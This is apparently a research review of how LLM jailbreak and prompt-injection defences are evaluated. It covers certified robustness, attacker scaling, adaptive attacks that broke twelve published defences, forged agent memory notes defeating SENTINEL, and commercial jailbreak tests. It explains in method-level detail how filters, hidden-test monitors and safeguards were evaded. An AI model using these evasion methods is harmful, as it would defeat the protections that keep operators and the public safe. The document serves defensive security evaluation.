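Suppose the detector flags a share $p$ of the copies of a harmful prompt, and an attacker then replaces $d$ of the prompt's tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, masking hides every token the attacker replaced. Those copies look exactly as they would have looked without the attack, so the detector treats them the same way. In the worst case, the attacker can make the detector pass all the other copies, which make up a share $1-\beta^d$. The share that the detector still flags is therefore at least

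$$p_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and two replaced tokens, masking hides both replacements in 1% of copies. If the detector flagged 99.9% of copies before the attack, it still flags at least 99.9% − 99% = 0.9% of them afterward. The system blocks the prompt if its threshold is at most 0.9%. With three replaced tokens, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero.

The proof holds for every choice of replacement tokens, including ones that no search would find. Because it doesn't depend on how the detector works, it makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker fully controls every copy in which a replaced token remains visible.

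The certified radius is the largest number of changed tokens for which the guarantee holds. With random replacement instead of masking, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt. A detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could not change the first ten tokens, only the rest of the request and some padding after it.

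To get these guarantees, Chen and colleagues had to set a threshold of 0.0046%, so about one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough to block a prompt. With a threshold of 10%, the average radius was zero. They chose the lower threshold using harmless prompts for which the detector flagged none of 100,000 copies, but they didn't check the false-alarm rate on a separate set. A filter that followed this rule literally would need tens of thousands of detector calls per prompt. The experiments used a million copies per prompt and took about two weeks in total on eight graphics processors.

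A larger radius is also not always better. If $\beta = 1$ and the first ten tokens stay untouched, the detector receives only those ten tokens. The radius is infinite because no change to the later text can alter the detector's output, but the detector also misses any harmful request that starts at the eleventh token.

For short requests, there is little room to improve on a radius of two, because Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could change 2.12 tokens on average before the request might stop being harmful. When they repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, the estimate rose to 14.6, but the certified radius for the Llama-3-8B detector reached only 6.6. Uniform random noise treats every token alike, so it is more likely to remove some of the information the detector needs when the request is longer.

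### How far apart are the two bounds?

Robustness can't be negative, so the upper bound of 0% for the deterministic defences is exact, provided that the judge was right.

For the randomised defences, the gap between the guarantee and the attack's upper bound is almost as wide as it can be. When the attacker controlled 20 tokens, the attack on masking gave upper bounds of 80% to 88%, depending on the model. At $\beta = 0.25$, the setting used for added strings, masking hides seven given tokens in about 0.006% of copies, just above the threshold, and eight in about 0.0015%, below it. The guarantee therefore can't extend past seven tokens, even with a detector that flags every copy of the original prompt. There is no guarantee against 20 tokens, so true worst-case robustness could be anywhere from 0% to the attack's upper bound.

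Even this comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Chen and colleagues warn that the two bounds are not directly comparable. The attack bound depends on whether the target's answer contains a refusal, while the certificate covers only a detector's verdict. The certificate also assumes that the attacker replaces tokens without inserting or deleting any, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. The certified defence that Schwinn and colleagues broke had the same weakness.

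### How a bound ages

An upper bound on an unchanged target's robustness stays valid as attackers improve, but it becomes less informative. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker model matters by testing more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part wouldn't affect the results. Each attacker tried to make its target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request, using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks that imitate human persuasion.

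MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, served as the measure of general ability. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the strongest attacker.

The earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), gives a formula for a typical target. Let $a$ and $t$ be the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and let $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The fitted success rate is

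$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.5\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.7.$$

Suppose a developer tests a target that scores 0.80, using an attacker that scores 0.62, about as high as the best attacker in the study. The formula predicts an 11% success rate, so the developer reports 89% robustness. If someone later repeats the test with a stronger attacker, the formula predicts a success rate of 33% for an attacker that scores 0.80 and 63% for one that scores 0.90. The latter would lower measured robustness to 37%, even though the target is unchanged.

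The worst case within a fixed budget can also get worse over time. A jailbreak that once took weeks of skilled work may cost a few dollars after someone releases a better attacker model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

The formula is too simple for precise forecasts. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training, and the researchers left them out of the general trend. Better attack methods also shift the curve, and training a model specifically to attack can shift it too. Attackers' MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences predicted success better than their scores in science and engineering, so general ability may partly be a proxy for skill at persuasion.

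Panfilov and colleagues' forecast for human attackers deserves particular caution. They model a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 0.898 and predict that people will become less effective as models improve. But exam scores are a poor measure of how good someone is at breaking models, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers still succeeded in every scenario they tested.

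### The search for a standard attack

If every defence were tested with the same strong attack, none would look better than the others merely because it faced a weaker search. AutoAttack largely served this purpose for image classifiers. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have had no equivalent because the requirements are harder to meet together. A standard attack has to work without access to the weights, on any combination of model and filters, at a reasonable cost and with little manual work. It should also transfer to new requests and models, and aim for harmful answers instead of merely avoiding refusals.

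Existing attacks meet only some of these requirements. Gradient attacks need the weights and can't easily work through separate filters. Many attacker models depend on hand-written instructions, and the strongest adaptive attacks take a lot of computing power or expert time.

The researchers' own method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains an attacker model on a judge's scores, as reinforcement-learning attacks do. The attacker learns from pairs of prompts, one that drew a harmful answer and one that didn't, and trains on each pair several times to save queries. IHO needs only the target's text output, so it treats the model and its filters as a single system.

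The researchers trained IHO on 60 harmful requests and held back another 40. They compared it with seven other attacks, nearly all of which had the same budget of 512 answers per request. The table gives success rates as scored by the automated judge. The defences named after Llama-3-8B are ways of retraining it to resist attacks.

| Target | Best other attack, 60 requests | IHO, 60 requests | Best other attack, 40 new requests | IHO, 40 new requests |
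|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a filter | 38% | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 73% | 72% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 32% | 62% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers and a filter | 13% | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 22% | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous adversarial training | 42% | 57% | 45% | 53% |

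On undefended models, IHO did about as well as the best existing attacks. Its advantage was largest on some of the well-defended targets, where a weak search overstates robustness the most. GCG never succeeded against circuit breakers, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have reported 100% robustness. With IHO, measured robustness on the same 60 requests was 38%.

The researchers also tried IHO on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed content filter. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on the live service succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the better of two other attacks. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better, at 92.5%. Limbach and colleagues suggest that this attacker learned more because Qwen gave harmful answers more often early in training, which provided more successes to learn from. Training on a less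 robust surrogate can therefore work better than training on the target itself, although IHO transferred poorly between models that differed greatly in robustness.

All these rates depend on the judge. A human check of a sample of answers showed that automated judges could overstate success by as much as 213%, although IHO still led after correction. Since IHO trains on a judge's scores, a standard attack of this kind would need a reliable standard judge.

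Unlike the strongest tests, IHO also isn't redesigned for the defence it is testing. Limbach and colleagues call it "adapting" instead of adaptive because it only adjusts to the target's answers. AutoAttack has the same limitation, and it greatly overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

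## What have adaptive attacks found?

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defences. Developers had claimed attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations, and they published the study at the computer security conference USENIX Security in 2026.

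### Twelve defences of four kinds

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimisation.

Another three defenses retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which are meant to stop prompt injections.

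Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that label text as safe or unsafe. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and encounters a prompt injection in an email, file or calendar entry. They attacked these eight with an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier injections and a critic model scored each result from 1 to 10. They used reinforcement learning against the other four defences, and also used gradients against RPO.

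The table gives attack success rates. The static column shows how often AgentDojo's fixed attack template worked, so it has a dash for three defences tested on other benchmarks. For Data Sentinel, the static column shows the developers' own result. The AgentDojo rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained Llama model.

| Defence | Kind | Adaptive attack used | Static | Adaptive |
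|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | Search | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 5% (developers reported 2%) | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Search | 15% | 90% |
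| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Reinforcement learning | near 0% | over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden test | Search | 0% | 89% |

The static template worked on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro only 30% of the time, while the search always worked. On undefended GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, the template never worked, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. So a developer who used the static template to test a useless defence on GPT-5 Mini would have measured 100% robustness.

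### What the attackers could see

The attackers' access varied by defence. The search attack on the filters used each filter's verdict and confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used a judge model's rating and the probability that the target assigned to a harmful answer. The attacker model in these experiments also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

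Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power. The reinforcement-learning attacks ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

For every combination of model and defence, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the typical effort. Still, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and breaking most of these defences didn't take an enormous number of queries.

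### Why each kind of defence failed

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task, so they remind the model of that task. The search found injections that presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the task. Emphasising the user's request doesn't help against these, because the model already treats the malicious action as part of that request.

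RPO's developers optimised its protective prompt against a collection of existing attacks, and the prompt didn't generalise to new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defences and those that worked without them.

The training defences also relied on attacks that their developers had generated in advance. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly beat them by imitating messages from the system itself. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early adversarial training for image classifiers, which also failed when developers used a fixed set of altered images instead of generating new ones throughout training.

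The filters failed because many of the successful injections read like notes about ordinary office procedure, such as a requirement to log a change before making it. A filter that sees such a note but not its context can't block it without also blocking many genuine ones.

The filters were already blocking too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with PIGuard. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the lowest rate in the table, but that may be partly because PIGuard tends to block things in general. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters' small gains would survive if someone tuned them to a practical rate of false alarms.

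The Data Sentinel defence prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so the system flags the text. The attacker evaded this check by redefining the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The target model was supposed to either judge a text's sentiment or detect spam. The attacker made it do the other task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it could without the defence.

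### The value of knowing the defence

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason for it, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. By chance, it found injections that worked in the first run but not in the second. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker the MELON paper and code. The attacker quickly started writing injections that took effect only if the agent wasn't summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

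Knowing about the defence cut the attacker's failure rate from 24% to 5%. A developer who tested MELON with the uninformed search would have overestimated its robustness almost fivefold. Keeping the defence secret would not have made it robust, since an attacker who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time.

### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote injections one at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. They didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Shorter injections scored higher, which encouraged people to keep refining a prompt after it worked.

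Participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

At least one person succeeded on each of 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. Up to about 500 people worked on each scenario, whereas the search had a single run with no restarts, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people.

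Most submissions failed. In one challenge, 0.2% of submissions against undefended GPT-5 Mini succeeded. At that rate, 1,000 independent submissions would still have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. The competition is good evidence that working attacks exist and that a crowd can find them, but weaker evidence of how quickly one skilled attacker would find one.

The success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well a defence works. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% succeeded with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much easier to attack. The same task appeared with and without the defence, so participants may have reused prompts that worked in the other version. Different people may also have attempted each version.

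### Errors by the judges

Automated scoring gave misleading results in several of these experiments. The StruQ test measured whether an attacker could make the model output a particular phrase. The attacker model could choose the phrase as well as the surrounding text, and it learned to repeat a string many times because language models tend to continue repetition. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about StruQ.

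AgentDojo automatically checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. This check was sometimes wrong, so human judges ruled on submissions that participants appealed. Nasr and colleagues warn that judge models, including the one supplied with HarmBench, are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

### How far the twelve results reach

The defences can't be ranked by the rates in the table, because the benchmarks, attacks and levels of access differ. Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original style of test where they could. Attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers both reached 100%, but success meant making the model print a chosen phrase in the first case and obtaining harmful content in the second.

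Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten results are about prompt injections, where the attacker usually wants an action that would be acceptable if the user had asked for it. The weaknesses are probably similar, because all twelve defences depend on how a model reacts to text the attacker writes. But two defences are a small sample for conclusions about jailbreak defences in general.

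The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance between samples of that size. This is some evidence against the conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. However, the gap may come from variation between runs of the search, which the researchers say is large. They also believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

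The twelve defences were not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often can't decide what to do until it has read the untrusted text, such as an email.

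### The same gap in other tests

Google DeepMind had found a similar gap a few months earlier. Shi and colleagues tested defences added to Gemini 2.0 with non-adaptive attacks, then with attacks adapted to each defence. One attack refines injections according to their estimated chance of success. Adapting it to Spotlighting raised its success rate from 18.0% to 82.4%. Adapting TAP to a defence that puts examples of injections in the prompt raised its success rate from 67.6% to 98.4%.

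The static test was much more misleading about Spotlighting than about the defence based on examples. It made Spotlighting look worth deploying, but Spotlighting failed against the adaptive attack. The static test had already shown that the example-based defence was weak, and the adaptive attack showed it was weaker still. Spotlighting also failed in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which used a different attack and a later version of Gemini. Seven researchers worked on both studies, so the second result isn't fully independent confirmation.

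Shi and colleagues are more optimistic about training than the results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign might suggest. They found that training Gemini 2.5 on attacks made it harder to attack, without noticeably harming its other abilities. They claim only that training improves resilience to known attacks, and they recommend further defences around the model.

Developers were still publishing fragile defences in 2026. In the preprint *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) attacked SENTINEL, a defence for AI agents that keep notes on their own work. An attacker who can write to those notes may add a false record of a completed safety check, so the agent skips the check. SENTINEL scores the notes for suspicious phrases and formats and removes any notes that score too high.

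Rahman and Kim's reconstruction of SENTINEL stopped all 180 basic forgeries on each of three models. Rahman and Kim then wrote forgeries that avoided the suspicious phrases. On GPT-4o, these succeeded in 295 of 300 trials without SENTINEL and in all 300 with it. An automated attacker that had the list of phrases found a working forgery in its first batch of eight on every model. SENTINEL's developers had warned that rewording might defeat it, but left testing this to others.

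The reworded notes fooled GPT-4o in nearly every trial and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 44%. Rahman and Kim suggest this is because stronger models better understand what a note implies. Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. This appears to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The difference may be that a jailbreak asks for something the model has learned to refuse, whereas an injection or a false note exploits the model's tendency to help.

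Rahman and Kim's replacement for SENTINEL ignores the notes and uses a separate log, kept by trusted code, of the checks the agent carried out. The agent may skip a check only if the log shows that it was already done. None of 300 reworded forgeries worked against this replacement on any model. No outside group has attacked it yet, but rewording a note can't add an entry to the log.

The same approach seems hard to apply to jailbreaks. The log works because the attacker's text can't change whether the check took place. With a jailbreak, the harm is usually in the model's answer, so a person or model has to read text that the attacker has influenced and decide whether to allow it.

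### Known attacks on deployed models

The defences in the 2025 study were mostly research prototypes, tested one at a time. Companies now protect their leading models with several layers of defence, and some of these hold up well against attacks that are already public.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published a comparison of four commercial models. It combined more than 60 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by an expert. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

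| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

In Grok's weakest domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost only $24.

Expertise mattered much more than the number of attempts. Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok, and the expert's combinations produced 385. If each attack counts once, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

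The test clearly separates the two pairs of models, but the $14,200 figure for the stronger pair isn't a firm minimum cost for a jailbreak if it is simply what the unsuccessful search cost. A method that finds one jailbreak per $14,200 on average still has a 37% chance of finding none after spending that amount. More importantly, the figure applies only to this method.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible. It left out attacks that adjust to each refusal, so in this report's terms the test was static, though large and varied.

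### Adaptive attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes much stronger tests of the GPT-5.6 models' safeguards. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps.

With the safeguards set not to block anything, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its abilities. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. Even that rate can mean that the jailbreak gets past the safeguards at nearly every step, because each task gives them many chances to intervene. An attack that gets past them 99% of the time at each step has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps, if the steps are independent.

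OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the success rate of this jailbreak fell to 0%. This is a static result, because the search found the jailbreak before the change. A new search against the strengthened safeguards might find another that works.

Outside testers provided evidence that this can happen. The UK AI Security Institute, which had previously broken two companies' classifiers with one bit of feedback per query, tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds. After each round, OpenAI tried to fix what the Institute had found. The testers could read the exact text of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

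The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its full abilities. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak the Institute reported. The Institute expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

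As in the 2025 competition, people did well where automation struggled. OpenAI's very large automated search produced a jailbreak that succeeded on one task in ten, while the Institute's testers repeatedly found working jailbreaks within hours. But OpenAI doesn't report the Institute's success rate on CyberGym, and the testers may also have used automated tools.

### Why a failed weak attack proves little

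FAR.AI and the Institute both tested GPT-5.6 safeguards against cyber misuse and got opposite results. Three differences between the tests could explain this. FAR.AI used known techniques, while the Institute designed attacks for this target. The Institute's testers also saw the safeguards' internal reasoning and verdicts, which FAR.AI's attacks didn't use. Finally, the Institute found its jailbreaks before launch, in versions that OpenAI later changed, whereas FAR.AI reported on GPT-5.6 Sol after launch. It is also unclear from OpenAI's account which of the three GPT-5.6 models the Institute attacked.

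The two results therefore don't contradict each other. They don't prove that the launched version of GPT-5.6 Sol has a universal jailbreak, but the Institute's results make one likely. Each earlier round of fixes left other jailbreaks that testers found in the next round, and there is no obvious reason why the last round of fixes should have been different.

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak does little to change that conclusion. A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded on a vulnerable target. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that skilled testers could find a universal jailbreak in a particular target, and a test of known techniques then finds none. If the test would detect only 10% of the targets that skilled testers could break, the chance falls to 89%. If it would detect 95% of them, the chance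 falls to 31%.

The known techniques found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, but they are likely to miss most of the remaining weaknesses in a system whose developers have already trained its safeguards against published attacks. A test that uses them can therefore be good at identifying badly protected systems without being good at telling a well-protected system from a nearly unbreakable one.

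Testing of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6's predecessor, went similarly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version.

Safeguards have nevertheless become harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading AI companies, Davies reports that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also describes large improvements in safeguards, though protection still varies between companies. Recording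 only whether testers broke a system would miss this progress, because they succeeded both before and after safeguards improved.

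## What do worst-case results say about real attackers?

The testers who broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards could read OpenAI's written policy and see the classifiers' verdicts during testing. Almost nobody who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack can do that. A developer might therefore object that such tests measure protection against a very rare kind of attacker, and that this is even more true of tests on a private copy.

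### The case that the tests are too pessimistic

An outsider has no copy of a closed model, so they have to search for a jailbreak on the live service, where the provider sees every failed prompt. The one-bit attack on two companies' classifiers needed at least 660,000 queries, on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. If half of those queries had triggered a block, and the companies had closed each account after 50 blocks, the attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts.

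Most would-be attackers also lack the skill. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a "novice", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice is unlikely to design an attack against a particular classifier. If somebody does find a working prompt, the provider may patch the weakness before many people can use it.

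Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the US government restricted exports of the model, and users lost access to it for three weeks. Yet the same request also got less capable models, including the open Kimi K2.7, to find the same security holes. This account rests on limited public detail, but it suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have.

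### Which replies fit which models

The objection fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because every attacker has a copy. The developer can't close an attacker's account or patch copies that people already hold. A jailbreak test may even overestimate such a model's safety, since attackers can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that retraining would be a trivial way to ruin an image classifier's accuracy but counts as a real attack on a language model.

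The possibility that someone steals a closed model's weights is a weak argument for jailbreak testing. A thief could also retrain the model, so the useful defence is to guard the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* excludes protection against theft from its scope. Clymer and colleagues assume in their safety case that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards.

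For a closed chatbot that the public can use, the best argument that worst-case results matter is that people share what they find. One skilled person can do the whole search, and everyone else needs only the finished prompt. If 10,000 people use a universal jailbreak that took 800,000 queries to find, the search took 80 queries per user. Clymer and colleagues point out that the finder doesn't have to be malicious. Some of the jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* used components that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. The provider can read the same forums, though, so a prompt shared among a few people may last longer than one that anybody can look up.

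A provider of a public service also can't know who will attack it. If one user in ten million had the skill and the desire to cause a disaster, a service with 500 million users would have about 50 such people. These rare users matter most where a single success could be catastrophic. For offences such as spam, where harm builds up over many small cases, the typical attacker matters more than the most skilled one.

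The objection is strongest when the provider offers the model only to vetted customers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists, who might get access to dangerous capabilities after an identity check. The provider can trace each prompt to a known person, so the remaining risk is mostly that a customer is dishonest or an account is stolen.

A well-defended model lowers overall risk only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) notes that someone refused by one model can take the request to another. Strong safeguards therefore matter most for capabilities that less protected models lack.

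### The defences that a copy leaves out

The AI Security Institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, limit what people can obtain once they have access. Access safeguards keep threat actors off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other defences effective over time. A copy of the target model normally reproduces only the system safeguards.

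Rate limits slow down a live search. At 1,000 queries a day per account, 660,000 queries take almost two years with one account but less than a week with 100. The effectiveness of both rate limits and bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer checks customers' identities for this reason, which makes it hard for a banned user to come back without raising suspicion.

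Monitoring across many queries can reveal a search that isn't apparent from any single prompt. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may not flag a prompt, but a hundred versions of it that differ by a few words are recognisable as an attempt to get past a filter. In the hypothetical system, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. A person reviews the worst cases and can report the user to the authorities. An attacker can respond by spreading the search across accounts or by doing most of it on a surrogate.

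Developers can patch a jailbreak only after someone has found it, so even daily patching comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer. The hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Real companies make no such promises. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, reports that developers listen to researchers but dispute the severity of findings, set the timetable for fixes themselves, and don't guarantee that they will act. It adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

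A developer can't estimate overall risk by multiplying the success rate of attacks on a copy by the share of attackers who evade bans on the live service. Bans, rate limits and monitoring mostly penalise failed attempts, so people who have already developed a working prompt on a copy may never trigger a ban. If attacks on a copy unlock 85% of requests, and bans stop 90% of people who search for a jailbreak on the live service, the overall risk isn't necessarily 8.5%.

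### Testing access separately

In the main evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, but lets them continue. If it banned them, they would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods, such as using stolen documents, that testers can't try.

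Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak in 30 hours and would have lost 12 accounts to bans in that time. If the other team needs five hours to replace an account, the adjusted time is 30 + 12 × 5 = 90 hours. A developer who published only the 90 would be attributing the delay from bans to the safeguard. Publishing both figures lets readers see that an attacker with a copy would need about 30 hours of searching, and that someone who receives the prompt from a friend would need almost none.

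Patching also needs separate treatment, because a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can run every request on the list in an afternoon, while a real novice might be able to use only a few answers before the next patch. In the example, the developer patches every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first, because experts think three is the most a novice could benefit from in a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can also make several variations of each one and give them to different testers to get more data on how well patching works.

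### How test results enter decisions

Companies usually start with what a model can do when deciding which safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that each member has published a framework with capability thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold gets additional safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them.

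The company then has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. It may do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. In an inability case, the company argues that the model isn't capable enough to help a malicious user, so jailbreak results hardly matter. In a control case, it accepts that the model is dangerous and relies on the measures around it, so the argument fails if those measures are easy to get past.

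It isn't obvious what attack success rate should be low enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the problem that the 2025 safety case addresses, by turning testers' effort into an estimate of harm. Let $a$ be the expected number of serious misuse attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time that people put into an attempt, and $p(t)$ the probability of success after time $t$. The annual risk is

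$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer. If a user makes $Q$ harmful requests per day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ extra days, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

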